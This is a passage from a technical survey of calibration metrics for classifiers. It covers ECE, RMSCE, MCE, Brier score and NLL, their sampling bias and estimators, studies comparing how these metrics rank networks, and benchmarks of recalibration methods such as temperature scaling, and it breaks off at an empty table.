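Noise inflates the estimate less when the true error is large, because the squares of the two add. In the example with 15 bins, a true RMSCE of 0.10 would give an estimate of about $\sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.049^2} = 0.111$, an overestimate of 0.011. The bias is therefore largest for well-calibrated models, including newly recalibrated ones.

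To check how much of an estimate noise could explain, an evaluator can replace the real outcomes with random ones drawn from the model's stated probabilities, recompute the metric, and repeat this many times. The results show what a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would score. This check is especially useful for MCE, which is the most inflated of the three. In the example, it would show that an MCE of 0.10 is no evidence of miscalibration.

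### Subtracting the noise

For RMSCE, an evaluator can estimate the noise in each bin and subtract it. Kumar and colleagues took this debiased estimator from meteorology. It estimates squared RMSCE as

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left[(\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b)^2 - \frac{\bar{y}_b(1-\bar{y}_b)}{n_b - 1}\right].$$

The last term is the expected squared deviation due to chance. In the earlier example of 100 predictions, the three squared gaps were 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.0625, and the corrections are 0.0018, 0.0048 and 0.0233. Subtracting the corrections lowers the weighted sum from 0.0085 to 0.0033, so more than half of the original squared error was expected from chance. The estimated RMSCE falls from 0.092 to 0.058.

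Kumar and colleagues prove that the correction also reduces the amount of data needed. To estimate squared RMSCE to within 50%, the ordinary estimator needs a number of cases roughly proportional to the number of bins $B$, while the debiased estimator needs roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{B}$, because random errors in different bins partly cancel. The proof applies to models that output only $B$ different probabilities and use each of them often enough. They confirm the advantage on CIFAR-10 by drawing small samples from 7,000 evaluation images and treating the calibration error on all 7,000 as the truth.

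The correction can't recover gaps that cancel within a bin, so it helps most with narrow bins. It can also give a negative estimate when the true error is small. For ECE, Kumar and colleagues offer a similar correction that worked well in their experiments, but they don't prove that it needs less data.

### Almost identical predictions, very different ECE

ECE has another problem, even when the true rates are known. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, illustrate it with two equally common inputs, one always negative and the other always positive. A model that predicts 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated. The table shows the effect of moving each prediction 0.01 towards its outcome.

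| Metric | 0.50 for both inputs | 0.49 and 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, RMSCE and MCE | 0 | 0.49 |
| Brier score | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| NLL | 0.693 | 0.673 |

An even smaller change would bring ECE even closer to 0.5 and the Brier score closer to 0.25. ECE is therefore discontinuous, so two models can make almost the same predictions and have very different ECEs. The Brier score hardly changes because it goes from being all refinement to being all calibration error.

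Here too, the binned ECE varies erratically with the number of bins. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both predictions fall in the middle bin and the binned ECE is zero. With an even number, a bin edge at 0.5 separates them and the binned ECE is nearly 0.5.

In one sense the high ECE is correct. Anyone who trusts the 0.51 badly underestimates an event that is certain, and recalibration could make these predictions perfect. But a neural network may give every input a slightly different confidence, and its ECE then depends on differences between neighbouring confidences that are too small to detect with a test set.

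### Distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues propose measuring how far a model's predictions are from those of the nearest perfectly calibrated model. This distance from calibration is

$$\min_{g}\; E\,|f(X) - g(X)|,$$

where $f(X)$ is the model's prediction for input $X$ and $g$ can be any perfectly calibrated model. For the predictions of 0.49 and 0.51 it is at most 0.01, because the model that always predicts 0.5 is calibrated. It never exceeds ECE, since replacing each prediction with its true rate gives a calibrated model at a distance equal to the ECE. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out that if a model's predictions change by 0.01 on average, its distance from calibration changes by at most 0.01.

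Predictions and outcomes alone don't determine a model's distance from the nearest calibrated model. Suppose a model predicts 0.4 for half of all cases, where the true rate is 0.6, and 0.6 for the other half, where the true rate is 0.4. Its ECE is 0.2. If all cases within each half have the same risk, the nearest calibrated model predicts 0.5 for everyone, so the distance is 0.1.

But suppose a fifth of the cases at 0.4 are certain to be positive, a fifth of those at 0.6 are certain to be negative, and the rest each have a 0.5 probability of being positive. Swapping the predictions for the two groups of certain cases makes the model calibrated. This moves 20% of all predictions by 0.2, so the distance is at most 0.04. The predictions and outcomes have the same distribution in both situations, and only the inputs differ.

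The exact distance is also hard to compute. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing it is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The number of test cases needed to estimate the distance grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs.

Błasiok and colleagues therefore recommend approximations. One of them, smooth calibration error, is the largest possible value of

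$$E\,[w(C)(A - C)],$$

where the weight $w$ must lie between −1 and 1 and can't change faster than the confidence does. Without the second restriction, the weight could be 1 wherever the model is underconfident and −1 wherever it is overconfident, and the result would be ECE. With the restriction, the weights at 0.49 and 0.51 can differ by at most 0.02, so the two-input example scores only about 0.005.

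They also suggest that people who want to keep using bins add the average bin width to the binned ECE. The population value of this sum is never below the distance from calibration. But with 15 equal-width bins the width is 0.067, so a binned ECE of 0.02 guarantees only that a calibrated model exists within a distance of 0.087.

The simulations started with perfectly calibrated predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1, then moved them either towards 0.5 or towards 0 and 1 without changing the outcomes. Test sets contained 1,000 or 10,000 cases. As the predictions approached 0.5, the distance from calibration and its recommended approximations shrank towards zero, but the binned ECE, calculated with 20 bins, approached 0.25 because predictions just above 0.5 had an average true rate of 0.75. The simulations use only one smooth family of errors. They show when ECE and distance from calibration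 disagree, but don't provide a better estimate of any of the five metrics.

### Simulations based on trained networks

No estimator of squared RMSCE can be accurate for every possible model and population, as Chatterjee and Barber show by adapting an earlier proof. If a model's predictions cover an interval around 0.5, then for any estimator and any size of test set, there are populations for which the average estimate is off by about 0.125 or more. An error of 0.125 is about as large as the squared RMSCE of a model whose predictions are all off by 0.35. Simulations therefore show how well an estimator works only for the kinds of true-rate curve they include, and their usefulness depends on whether real models have similar curves.

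*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) used simulations based on ten image classifiers. For each classifier, the researchers fitted a smooth distribution to the top-label confidences and a rising curve to how often predictions were correct at each confidence level. They then drew 1,000 simulated test sets from each fit and compared the average estimate of calibration error with the known value. They call their metric ECE, but they square the gaps between confidence and accuracy and take the root of the average, so their results apply to RMSCE.

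Equal-count bins gave less biased estimates than equal-width bins for every binned method tested. Networks trained on the smaller image collections gave most predictions a confidence near 1, which left the lower equal-width bins almost empty. The bias was greatest for perfectly calibrated models, as the calculation above suggests. With 200 test cases and equal-width bins, an estimate of 0.12 could correspond to a true error of 0.05 or 0.08, depending on how the model's confidences were distributed. In a separate simulation with evenly spread confidences, reliably detecting an error of 0.02 took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, the error had to exceed 0.10 to be detected reliably.

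Roelofs and colleagues also proposed a "sweep" method for choosing the number of bins. It keeps adding equal-count bins as long as bins with higher confidence also have higher observed rates. On the simulated networks, its average bias was about 30% smaller than that of the debiased estimator with 15 equal-count bins, but the debiased estimator was better for perfectly calibrated models.

They then tested whether a better estimate leads to a better choice of recalibration method. For each of the ten networks, they chose among temperature scaling, histogram binning (which replaces each confidence with the observed rate in its bin) and isotonic regression (which fits a rising step function). Using the sweep method, they picked the best option for seven networks. Using the standard estimate with 15 equal-width bins, they picked it for three, about as many as by random guessing.

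The sweep method was right for every network where the standard estimate was right, and for four others, but ten networks are too few to measure the advantage precisely. In this test, the researchers also had to estimate the true calibration error by fitting curves to the recalibrated networks. These curves always rise with confidence, and the sweep method makes the same assumption, so the comparison may favour it. The fits were approximate. One network had a measured error of 0.231, while data simulated from its fitted curves gave 0.197.

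Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View...*, relied less on assumed curves. They used CIFAR-5m, five million synthetic images on which networks perform much as they do on CIFAR-10. They estimated the true rates from one million held-out images using isotonic regression, which assumes only that the rates don't fall as confidence rises. After recalibrating three networks with six methods, they compared estimates of ECE on test sets of 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 images.

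For top-label confidence, fitting a smooth curve called beta calibration to the test set gave an average error of 0.0044, the lowest of the ten estimators. Isotonic regression had the second-highest average error, 0.0072, but it ranked the six recalibration methods best, with a rank correlation of 0.66 with the true order. A likely reason is that overestimating every method's calibration error by a similar amount doesn't change their order. Even the best ranking was far from perfect, so small differences in ECE between recalibrated models are weak evidence about which is better.

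### Estimating the error without bins

Berta and colleagues estimate calibration error from the improvement that recalibration produces. Their estimator, V-ECE, divides the test set into five parts, fits a recalibration function on four of them, and measures the improvement on the fifth. It repeats this for each part and averages the results. V-ECE tends to be too low because an imperfect recalibration function removes less than the full error. Estimates from methods that fit and measure on the same cases tend to be too high, because these methods count some of the noise as calibration error.

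For ECE, the recalibration function only has to show whether the true rate is above or below the confidence. A held-out case with confidence $c$ and outcome $a$ contributes $a - c$ if the function gives a value above $c$, and $c - a$ if it gives a value below. The average contribution equals the calibration gap if the direction is right, and the negative of the gap if it is wrong. The function is most likely to get the direction wrong where the gap is small, and there the mistake has little effect on the estimate.

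Squared RMSCE is harder to estimate because the size of the correction matters too. Suppose the confidence is 0.95 and the true rate is 0.90. A function that outputs 0.85 recovers the whole 0.05 gap for ECE. But 0.85 is as far from the true rate as 0.95 is, so the function doesn't improve the Brier score and recovers none of the squared gap.

Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on 176 two-class and 168 multiclass classifiers trained on tabular data. For each classifier, they used separate data to fit a model called TabICLv2 to the relation between predictions and real outcomes. They treated the fitted relation as the truth and drew new outcomes from it for test sets of 915 to 10,177 cases. In the two-class problems, the median true ECE was only 0.012. Noise alone would produce an ECE of that size with 10,000 predictions near 0.8 and 15 equal-count bins.

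In the two-class problems, V-ECE and one of its variants tied as the most accurate estimators of squared RMSCE, ahead of the debiased binned estimator. The extra complexity of V-ECE brought little benefit for two-class ECE. The standard version tied with the ordinary estimate from 15 equal-count bins, and a variant that used beta calibration was slightly better. With more classes, V-ECE was the most accurate method for all three errors tested, each of which compared the full probability vector with the true rates.

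V-ECE still substantially underestimated the squared error. In the two-class problems, its median estimate was 84% of the true ECE but only 37% of the true squared RMSCE, or about 61% of RMSCE. In ranking eight models on the same dataset by ECE, methods that fitted and measured on the same cases did better in two-class problems. This agrees with what Kängsepp and colleagues found for isotonic regression.

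The same procedure estimates the calibration part of NLL if log loss replaces the Brier score, although the benchmark didn't test this. The benchmark's simulated truth relies on the assumption that TabICLv2 learned realistic curves. Berta and colleagues warn that noise may make the fitted curves rougher than real ones, and that their two-class results mostly describe well-calibrated models.

Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE estimates squared RMSCE and has no settings to choose. It sorts the test cases by predicted probability and multiplies each case's error by the error of the next case:

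$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(a_i - c_i)(a_{i+1} - c_{i+1}).$$

If two cases have the same confidence $c$ and true rate $r$, and their outcomes are independent, the expected product of their errors is $(r-c)^2$. The Brier score multiplies each error by itself, which adds the refinement term $r(1-r)$. Multiplying each error by a neighbour's error avoids this term because the random parts of the two errors are independent.

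The expected value of rankECE provably never exceeds the true squared RMSCE. The shortfall is at most $(V+1)/n$, where $n$ is the number of cases and $V$ is the total amount by which the difference between true rate and confidence rises and falls as confidence goes from 0 to 1. If $V$ is 2, the shortfall is at most 0.0003 with 10,000 cases and 0.003 with 1,000. The second limit is larger than the squared RMSCE of a model that is off by 0.05 everywhere, which is 0.0025.

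Chatterjee and Barber simulated predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1 and set the true rates with formulas. These included a smooth curve, a curve with ten spikes, and a wave that oscillated faster as the prediction rose. On average, rankECE quickly approached the correct value as the test set grew. Using ten bins missed much of the error on the wave, while using one bin per 20 cases gave estimates that were consistently too high. Real models' errors may not oscillate this much, so the hardest curves probably exaggerate how badly ordinary bins perform.

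The binned estimates in these simulations also had no noise correction, so the results don't show whether rankECE is better than the debiased estimator. The results are also averages over 100 simulated test sets, so they don't show how much a single estimate can vary. For a perfectly calibrated model with 1,000 cases near 0.8, the paper's formula gives rankECE a standard deviation of about 0.005, which equals the squared RMSCE of a model that is off by 0.07 everywhere. The standard deviation of the debiased estimator with 15 bins would be about 0.0009. With a test set of that size, rankECE is worth the extra noise only if the true calibration gaps vary so quickly with confidence that they would cancel within the bins.

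## Studies of how the metrics rank trained networks

Nobody knows the true calibration error of a real network, so researchers can't check its ECE against the correct value as they can in a simulation. Instead, they score many networks with several metrics and compare the rankings. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, found weak agreement between the rankings. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, found that ECE, the Brier score and NLL mostly agreed. The two results are compatible because the studies compared different measures on very different sets of networks.

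### Rank correlation

Rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Spearman's version uses the difference $d_i$ between each model's positions in the two rankings of $n$ models:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Kendall's version takes every pair of models and subtracts the share of pairs in opposite order from the share in the same order.

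Suppose ECE ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and the Brier score ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Four models move by one place, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Of the ten pairs, eight are in the same order and two are reversed, so Kendall's correlation is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Kendall's correlation is usually lower than Spearman's, so a Spearman correlation from one study isn't directly comparable with a Kendall correlation from another.

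### Similar networks and 32 binned measures

Nixon and colleagues trained ten networks per dataset, all with the same architecture (the arrangement of a network's layers). They scored each network with 32 measures, which came from five two-way choices:

- equal-width or equal-count bins
- the top label only or every class's probability
- all classes pooled or each class separately
- all probabilities or only those above 0.01
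- absolute or squared gaps

The 32 measures include ECE and RMSCE but not MCE, the Brier score or NLL. For each kind of gap, the table gives the average rank correlation among the measures that use it.

| Dataset | Absolute gaps | Squared gaps |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.35 | 0.19 |

(The formula in the paper leaves out the square on $d_i$. This must be a misprint, because without the square no two rankings of ten models could score below 0.70.)

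Nixon and colleagues recommend squared gaps partly because of these correlations, but the evidence is weak. On MNIST, absolute gaps have the higher correlation. The correlation between two random rankings of ten models has a standard deviation of 0.33, and averaging over many pairs of measures doesn't remove that noise, because every pair uses the same ten networks. When the researchers varied the number of bins from 10 to 50, absolute gaps gave more stable rankings, with an average correlation of 0.535, compared with 0.425 for squared gaps.

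They also applied eight recalibration techniques to one CIFAR-10 network and ranked the results with all 32 measures. Six of the eight techniques came first on at least one measure. The effect of changing one choice at a time can be calculated from their published rankings, and the table gives the resulting Spearman correlations for top-label measures.

| Choice that changes | Choices that stay the same | Correlation |
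|---|---|---|
| Absolute or squared gaps | Equal-width bins | 0.81 |
| Absolute or squared gaps | Equal-count bins | 0.86 |
| Equal-width or equal-count bins | Absolute gaps | 0.31 |
| Equal-width or equal-count bins | Squared gaps | 0.31 |
| Pooled or separate classes | Equal-width bins, absolute gaps | 0.43 |

In this experiment, switching from equal-width to equal-count bins clearly changed the ranking much more than switching from ECE to RMSCE did, although eight techniques on one network are too few for precise correlations. Temperature scaling, for example, ranked first on ECE with equal-width bins and fifth with equal-count bins.

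### Thousands of different networks

Tao and colleagues used NATS-Bench, a public collection of trained image classifiers. It contains 39,234 designs, each trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a version of ImageNet reduced to 120 classes and 16 × 16 pixels, for a total of 117,702 networks. The researchers computed 102 measurements, 90 of which came from calculating five binned metrics, including ECE and MCE, with nine different numbers of bins, before and after temperature scaling.

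In their main comparison, Tao and colleagues used Kendall's correlation to compare how seven metrics ranked the 6,466 designs that differ in how their layers connect. Most of the metrics, including ECE, the Brier score and NLL, produced similar rankings. The pattern was similar in 11 vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier.

The exception was a class-by-class calibration error with equal-count bins, which correlated negatively with other widely used metrics on the reduced ImageNet. Tao and colleagues suggest that some of its bins cover too wide a range of probabilities. A wide bin can hide a large error. The test set has 3,000 images, or about 25 per class. Suppose a network gives one class a probability of 1 for 25 images, only ten of which belong to it, and 0 for the rest. Its confidence on those 25 images is too high by 0.60. With 15 equal-count bins, the top bin holds the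 200 highest probabilities for that class. If that bin includes all 25 images that really belong to the class, the average probability and the observed rate are both 25/200, so the measured gap is zero.

This explains how the measure can miss severe overconfidence, but not why the correlation was negative. Nixon and colleagues had recommended evaluating each class separately and using equal-count bins. That combination is safer on CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 test images per class.

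### Why the two studies differ

The choice of measures explains part of the difference between the two studies on CIFAR-10. All of Nixon and colleagues' measures were variants of binned calibration error, and half of them treated classes separately. Tao and colleagues found the most disagreement for measures of that kind. The size of the test set doesn't explain the difference, because both studies used the standard CIFAR-10 test images.

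The range of networks probably matters more. Suppose each metric's score is the sum of a quality that both metrics detect and a part that is specific to the metric. If the shared quality has a standard deviation of 0.05 across the networks and each specific part has one of 0.01, the correlation between the metrics is

$$\frac{0.05^2}{0.05^2 + 0.01^2} = 0.96.$$

If the networks are so similar that the shared quality has a standard deviation of only 0.01, the correlation falls to 0.50, even though the metrics haven't changed. Ten networks with one architecture differ from each other far less than thousands of designs do, especially when some of those designs are missing most of their connections.

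Tao and colleagues' results after temperature scaling support this explanation. Temperature scaling removes much of the networks' overconfidence, and therefore much of the difference between them. Afterwards, ECE with 100 bins had almost no correlation with ECE with 500 bins, even though both estimate the same error on the same networks. Correlations between metrics were also lower after temperature scaling for seven larger pretrained models.

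Sampling noise alone can change how models rank when their true differences are small. Berta and colleagues ranked eight multiclass models per dataset by estimated calibration error and compared these rankings with the true ones. For three kinds of calibration error, V-ECE's rankings had a correlation of about 0.8 with the true rankings, and no other estimator exceeded 0.73. If two rankings each had a correlation of 0.73 with the true ranking and their errors were independent, they would correlate with each other at only about 0.53.

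### Accuracy as a common cause

Metrics can also agree because they all depend on accuracy. Suppose three networks assign a confidence of 0.95 to every answer but differ in accuracy.

| Accuracy | ECE, RMSCE and MCE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.273 | 0.935 |
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.183 | 0.640 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.093 | 0.346 |

All five metrics rank the three networks in the same order as accuracy. If the confidence of every prediction instead equalled the network's true accuracy, ECE, RMSCE and MCE would be zero for all three networks. The Brier score and NLL would still rank them by accuracy, because their refinement terms also depend on accuracy.

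Accuracy can have a large effect on the Brier score. For networks that give every answer the same confidence, the refinement part of the score is 0.160 at 80% accuracy and 0.106 at 88%. If the 80% network were perfectly calibrated, the 88% network would need a gap of more than 0.23 between its confidence and its accuracy to have a worse Brier score.

Several studies find strong links between accuracy and the metrics. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) compared ways of building ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. The correlation between accuracy and log-likelihood (NLL with the sign reversed) was above 0.86, and above 0.95 after temperature scaling. Log-likelihood also had a strong linear correlation with the Brier score.

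*Clustered Calibration* (2025) reports Spearman correlations averaged over six model sizes. The correlation with accuracy was −0.83 for ECE and −0.70 for log loss. The correlation with the Brier score was 0.94 for ECE and 0.88 for log loss. ECE tracked the Brier score more closely than log loss did, although log loss is a proper score and ECE isn't part of any proper score. A high correlation in one set of models doesn't show that two metrics measure the same thing.

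*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the metrics still agree after the effect of accuracy is removed. The study covered image classifiers from several families, each a group of related designs in different sizes. NLL, the Brier score and the error rate were all highly correlated. The researchers fitted a straight line that predicted each model's NLL or Brier score from its error rate, then compared how far the models fell above or below the line. The relationships between families were still largely similar to those under ECE, which suggests that accuracy isn't the only reason the metrics agree. But the researchers judged the similarity from plots, and a straight line may not remove all of the effect of accuracy.

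Tao and colleagues also provide evidence that accuracy doesn't fully explain why the metrics agree. Among CIFAR-10 networks with more than 90% accuracy, the more accurate ones had lower ECE. Across all 6,466 designs, accuracy and ECE had no clear relationship, yet ECE, the Brier score and NLL still gave mostly similar rankings.

### Rankings at equal accuracy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, argue that comparisons of ECE or Brier scores are unfair unless the models have equal accuracy. They compared small and large versions of language models, and the same model with and without a "thinking" mode that reasons before answering. Across 40 comparisons, the differences in accuracy and ECE had a correlation of −0.67, so the more accurate model usually had the lower ECE.

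They then equalised accuracy in three ways. The first uses only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The second gives less weight to the more accurate model's correct answers and more to its wrong ones, so that its weighted accuracy equals the other model's. In the third, both models rate the same set of answers. Depending on the metric and method, equalising accuracy changed which model was better calibrated in 0% to 53% of the comparisons between small and large models, and in up to 65% of those between thinking and non-thinking modes.

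These reversals show that ECE rankings are closely tied to accuracy, but not that the original rankings were wrong. Suppose model A always assigns a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, while model B always assigns 0.8 and is right 70% of the time. A is perfectly calibrated, and B has an ECE of 0.10. Reweighting A's answers to an accuracy of 70% raises its ECE to 0.20, so B now appears better, but only because the reweighting changed how often A was correct. The original ECE is the relevant figure for checking whether a model's probabilities match how often it is correct, while the adjusted ECE is more useful for checking whether it assigns lower confidence when it is wrong.

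### Opposite conclusions from different bin counts

Guo and colleagues suggested in 2017 that larger and more accurate networks tend to be worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues found that by 2021 some of the most accurate image classifiers were also among the best calibrated. Within the BiT family of classifiers, ECE after temperature scaling was nearly a linear function of error rate, but whether it rose or fell with error rate depended on the number of bins.

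The cause is the noise described earlier, which inflates ECE less for more accurate models. Minderer and colleagues prove this for squared gaps, provided the models are at least 50% accurate and there are enough bins. The size of the effect for ECE can be illustrated with two hypothetical, perfectly calibrated networks tested on 40,000 images, the size of their main test set. One network gives every answer a confidence of 0.76, and the other gives every answer 0.88.

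| Equal-count bins | Expected ECE at 0.76 | Expected ECE at 0.88 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.054 | 0.041 | 0.013 |

For comparison, two of the BiT models had ECEs of 0.0185 and 0.0272, a difference of 0.0087. With enough bins, the extra noise in the less accurate model's measured ECE can exceed a real difference of that size.

*TypedBench* (2026) reports ECE, the Brier score and NLL together. To allow for this noise, it uses the random-outcome check described earlier, dividing each ECE by the average ECE from 200 sets of random outcomes. For a perfectly calibrated model, this ratio averages 1 but can reach about 1.5 by chance. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, an ECE of 0.04 would give a ratio of about 1 for a model whose confidence is always 0.8 and about 4 for one whose confidence is always 0.99, so only the second ratio would be evidence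 of miscalibration.

Because different versions of ECE, including RMSCE, can rank models differently, Minderer and colleagues recommend judging ECE and accuracy together. They prefer models for which no other model is both more accurate and better calibrated, and the set of such models rarely changed with the version of ECE. This approach works when models differ clearly in accuracy, but it doesn't help someone choose between two equally accurate models whose ECE ranking depends on the number of bins.

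### Comparing models after temperature scaling

Ashukha and colleagues argue that log-likelihoods should be compared only after tuning each model's temperature, because the original temperature can produce almost any ranking. In their clearest example, each network in an ImageNet ensemble receives a randomly cropped or flipped copy of the image. With 50 networks, these altered copies cut the error rate from 20.6% to 19.4%. They worsened the ensemble's NLL without tuning, but after tuning they improved it from 0.788 to 0.739. With five networks, the copies worsened the NLL even after tuning, from 0.823 to 0.855.

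To avoid tuning and testing on the same images, Ashukha and colleagues split the test set in half, fitted the temperature on one half and measured the NLL on the other, then swapped the halves. They repeated this with five random splits and averaged the results.

Tuning the temperature brings each network's NLL closer to its refinement part, which is the fair basis for comparison when recalibration is possible, although a single temperature can't correct every pattern of error. Tao and colleagues' results also support tuning first. On CIFAR-10, they found almost no correlation between a network's ECE before and after temperature scaling, so the original ranking was almost no help in predicting which networks would be best calibrated afterwards. A user who can't recalibrate a model should still compare the untuned scores, because those apply to the probabilities the user will receive.

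ECE after recalibration is not a substitute for NLL. The two may agree across thousands of ordinary networks and still move in opposite directions when someone adjusts a model to lower its ECE. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, show that trivial recalibration methods can look state of the art if researchers report only calibration error and accuracy. In the 100-prediction example from the start, replacing every confidence with the overall accuracy of 0.78 cuts ECE from 0.07 to zero and leaves accuracy unchanged. But the confidences are then as uninformative as the base-rate model's, so the Brier score rises from 0.150 to 0.172 and the NLL from 0.474 to 0.527.

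### Two close competitors

A high correlation between two metrics across many models mostly reflects pairs of models that are easy to rank. If two metrics have a correlation of 0.95 and their scores follow a bell curve, they rank about 90% of all pairs in the same order. A set of 6,466 networks has about 20.9 million pairs, so the two metrics would rank about 2.1 million of them in opposite order, mostly pairs with similar scores.

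| Difference on the first metric, in standard deviations | Chance that the second metric gives the same order |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 86% |
| 1 | 98% |

If two models differ by a tenth of a standard deviation on one metric, the other metric ranks them in the same order only slightly more than half the time. People choosing between the leading models for a task often face differences this small, because they have already ruled out the weak models.

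Even with a single metric, the ranking of networks may differ between datasets. In Tao and colleagues' study, a design's ECE on CIFAR-10 had little correlation with its ECE on CIFAR-100, although the two datasets contained the same images with different labels, according to the paper. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs, ECE on CIFAR-10 was negatively correlated with ECE on the reduced ImageNet.

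## Benchmarks of recalibration methods

Two networks usually differ in both calibration and accuracy, so it is hard to tell why one scores better. Comparing recalibration methods avoids most of this problem, because every method starts from the same trained model and changes only its probabilities. When two metrics give conflicting results for a method, researchers can usually work out why.

### Three common methods

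Every method needs held-out data, meaning cases with known outcomes that the model did not train on.

Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by one number, $T$, before softmax turns them into probabilities. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Without scaling, scores of 4, 2 and 1 become probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. With $T = 2$, the scores become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same. The standard procedure chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on the held-out data.

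Histogram binning sorts the held-out predictions into bins and replaces every later prediction with the observed accuracy in its bin. If 85 of 100 held-out predictions between 0.9 and 1 were correct, then later predictions of 0.91 and 0.999 both become 0.85.

Isotonic regression also uses observed rates, but it lets the data set the bin edges and requires that the rates never fall as the original prediction rises. It starts with the outcomes in order of prediction. Wherever a value is followed by a lower one, it averages the two, and it repeats this until no value is lower than the one before. Here is the result for five cases:

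| Original prediction | Outcome | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 |

The method merged 0.60 with 0.70 and 0.80 with 0.90, and three of its five outputs are exactly 0 or 1. Larger datasets produce more steps, but the lowest or highest step can still contain only one kind of outcome.

With more than two classes, people usually fit a separate histogram or isotonic function for each class against all the others, then divide the results by their sum. This can change which class has the highest predicted probability, and therefore the accuracy.

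### Why a better proper score means better calibration

A recalibration function receives only the model's output, so it can't add information about the case. The refinement part of a proper score therefore stays the same or gets worse. It stays the same if different outputs remain different, as they do under temperature scaling. It gets worse if the function merges outputs that have different true rates. The change in the expected score is then

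$$\text{improvement} = \text{fall in calibration part} - \text{rise in refinement part}.$$

Since the last term is never negative, any improvement must come from better calibration.

ECE leaves out the last term. If a wide bin contains equal numbers of predictions at 0.92 and 0.48, with true rates of 0.90 and 0.50, histogram binning replaces both predictions with 0.70.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
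| ECE | 0.02 | 0 |
| Calibration part of Brier | 0.0004 | 0 |
| Refinement part of Brier | 0.1700 | 0.2100 |
| Brier score | 0.1704 | 0.2100 |

The model's small errors have gone, along with its ability to tell the two groups apart.

### The 2017 results

Guo and colleagues popularized temperature scaling with a comparison of recalibration methods on 19 image and text classifiers. Besides the three methods above, they tested Bayesian binning, which averages many histogram binnings and gives more weight to those that better explain the held-out data. They also tested two extensions of temperature scaling. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, and matrix scaling lets each class's new score depend on the old scores of all the classes.

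They published separate tables for ECE, MCE and NLL. Comparing them cell by cell gives the number of classifiers that each method improved:

| Method | Improved ECE | Improved MCE | Improved NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning | 17 of 19 | 14 of 19 | 6 of 19 |
| Isotonic regression | 18 of 19 | 17 of 19 | 8 of 19 |
| Bayesian binning | 18 of 19 | 15 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Temperature scaling | 18 of 19 | 16 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
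| Vector scaling | 19 of 19 | 16 of 19 | 17 of 19 |
| Matrix scaling | 8 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 7 of 17 |

Guo and colleagues' statement that NLL roughly follows the trends of ECE holds for temperature and vector scaling but not for the first three methods, which lowered ECE and raised NLL in 34 of 57 cases. One of those three had the lowest ECE for six of the 19 classifiers, but none of them had the lowest NLL for any classifier.

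Three individual results show how far the metrics can diverge:

| Classifier and method | ECE | MCE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-110, Bayesian binning | 0.046 → 0.005 | 0.338 → 0.726 | 0.329 → 0.263 |
| Bird species ResNet-50, histogram binning | 0.092 → 0.043 | 0.301 → 0.254 | 0.979 → 1.623 |
| Film reviews in five grades, temperature scaling | 0.067 → 0.026 | 0.279 → 0.448 | 1.148 → 1.117 |

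In the first row, MCE more than doubled while the other two metrics improved. The worst bin's share of predictions can't exceed ECE divided by MCE, so the bin held at most 74 of the 10,000 test images. It may have held only one, because a single wrong prediction with a confidence of 0.726 would produce the same gap. Guo and colleagues warned that MCE seemed very sensitive to the binning scheme and less suited to small test sets. The MCE column above is therefore weak evidence of which methods reduce the worst error.

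The second row has a different cause. Histogram binning raised the bird classifier's error rate from 22.5% to 55.0% while halving its ECE. On ImageNet, it raised one network's error rate from 22.6% to 48.3% while lowering its ECE from 0.063 to 0.045.

### Log loss that worsens as accuracy improves

Guo and colleagues also tracked error and NLL on test images while training a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. When they cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, partway through training, both measures dropped immediately. NLL then rose for the rest of training, while the error rate kept falling, from 29% to 27%.

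Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all the training images correctly, it can lower its training NLL further only by becoming more confident. Some of its confident answers on new images are wrong, and NLL penalises them heavily.

In a simplified example, a network gives every prediction the same confidence. It is right 71% of the time with a confidence of 0.75, and later in training it is right 73% of the time with a confidence of 0.90.

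| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
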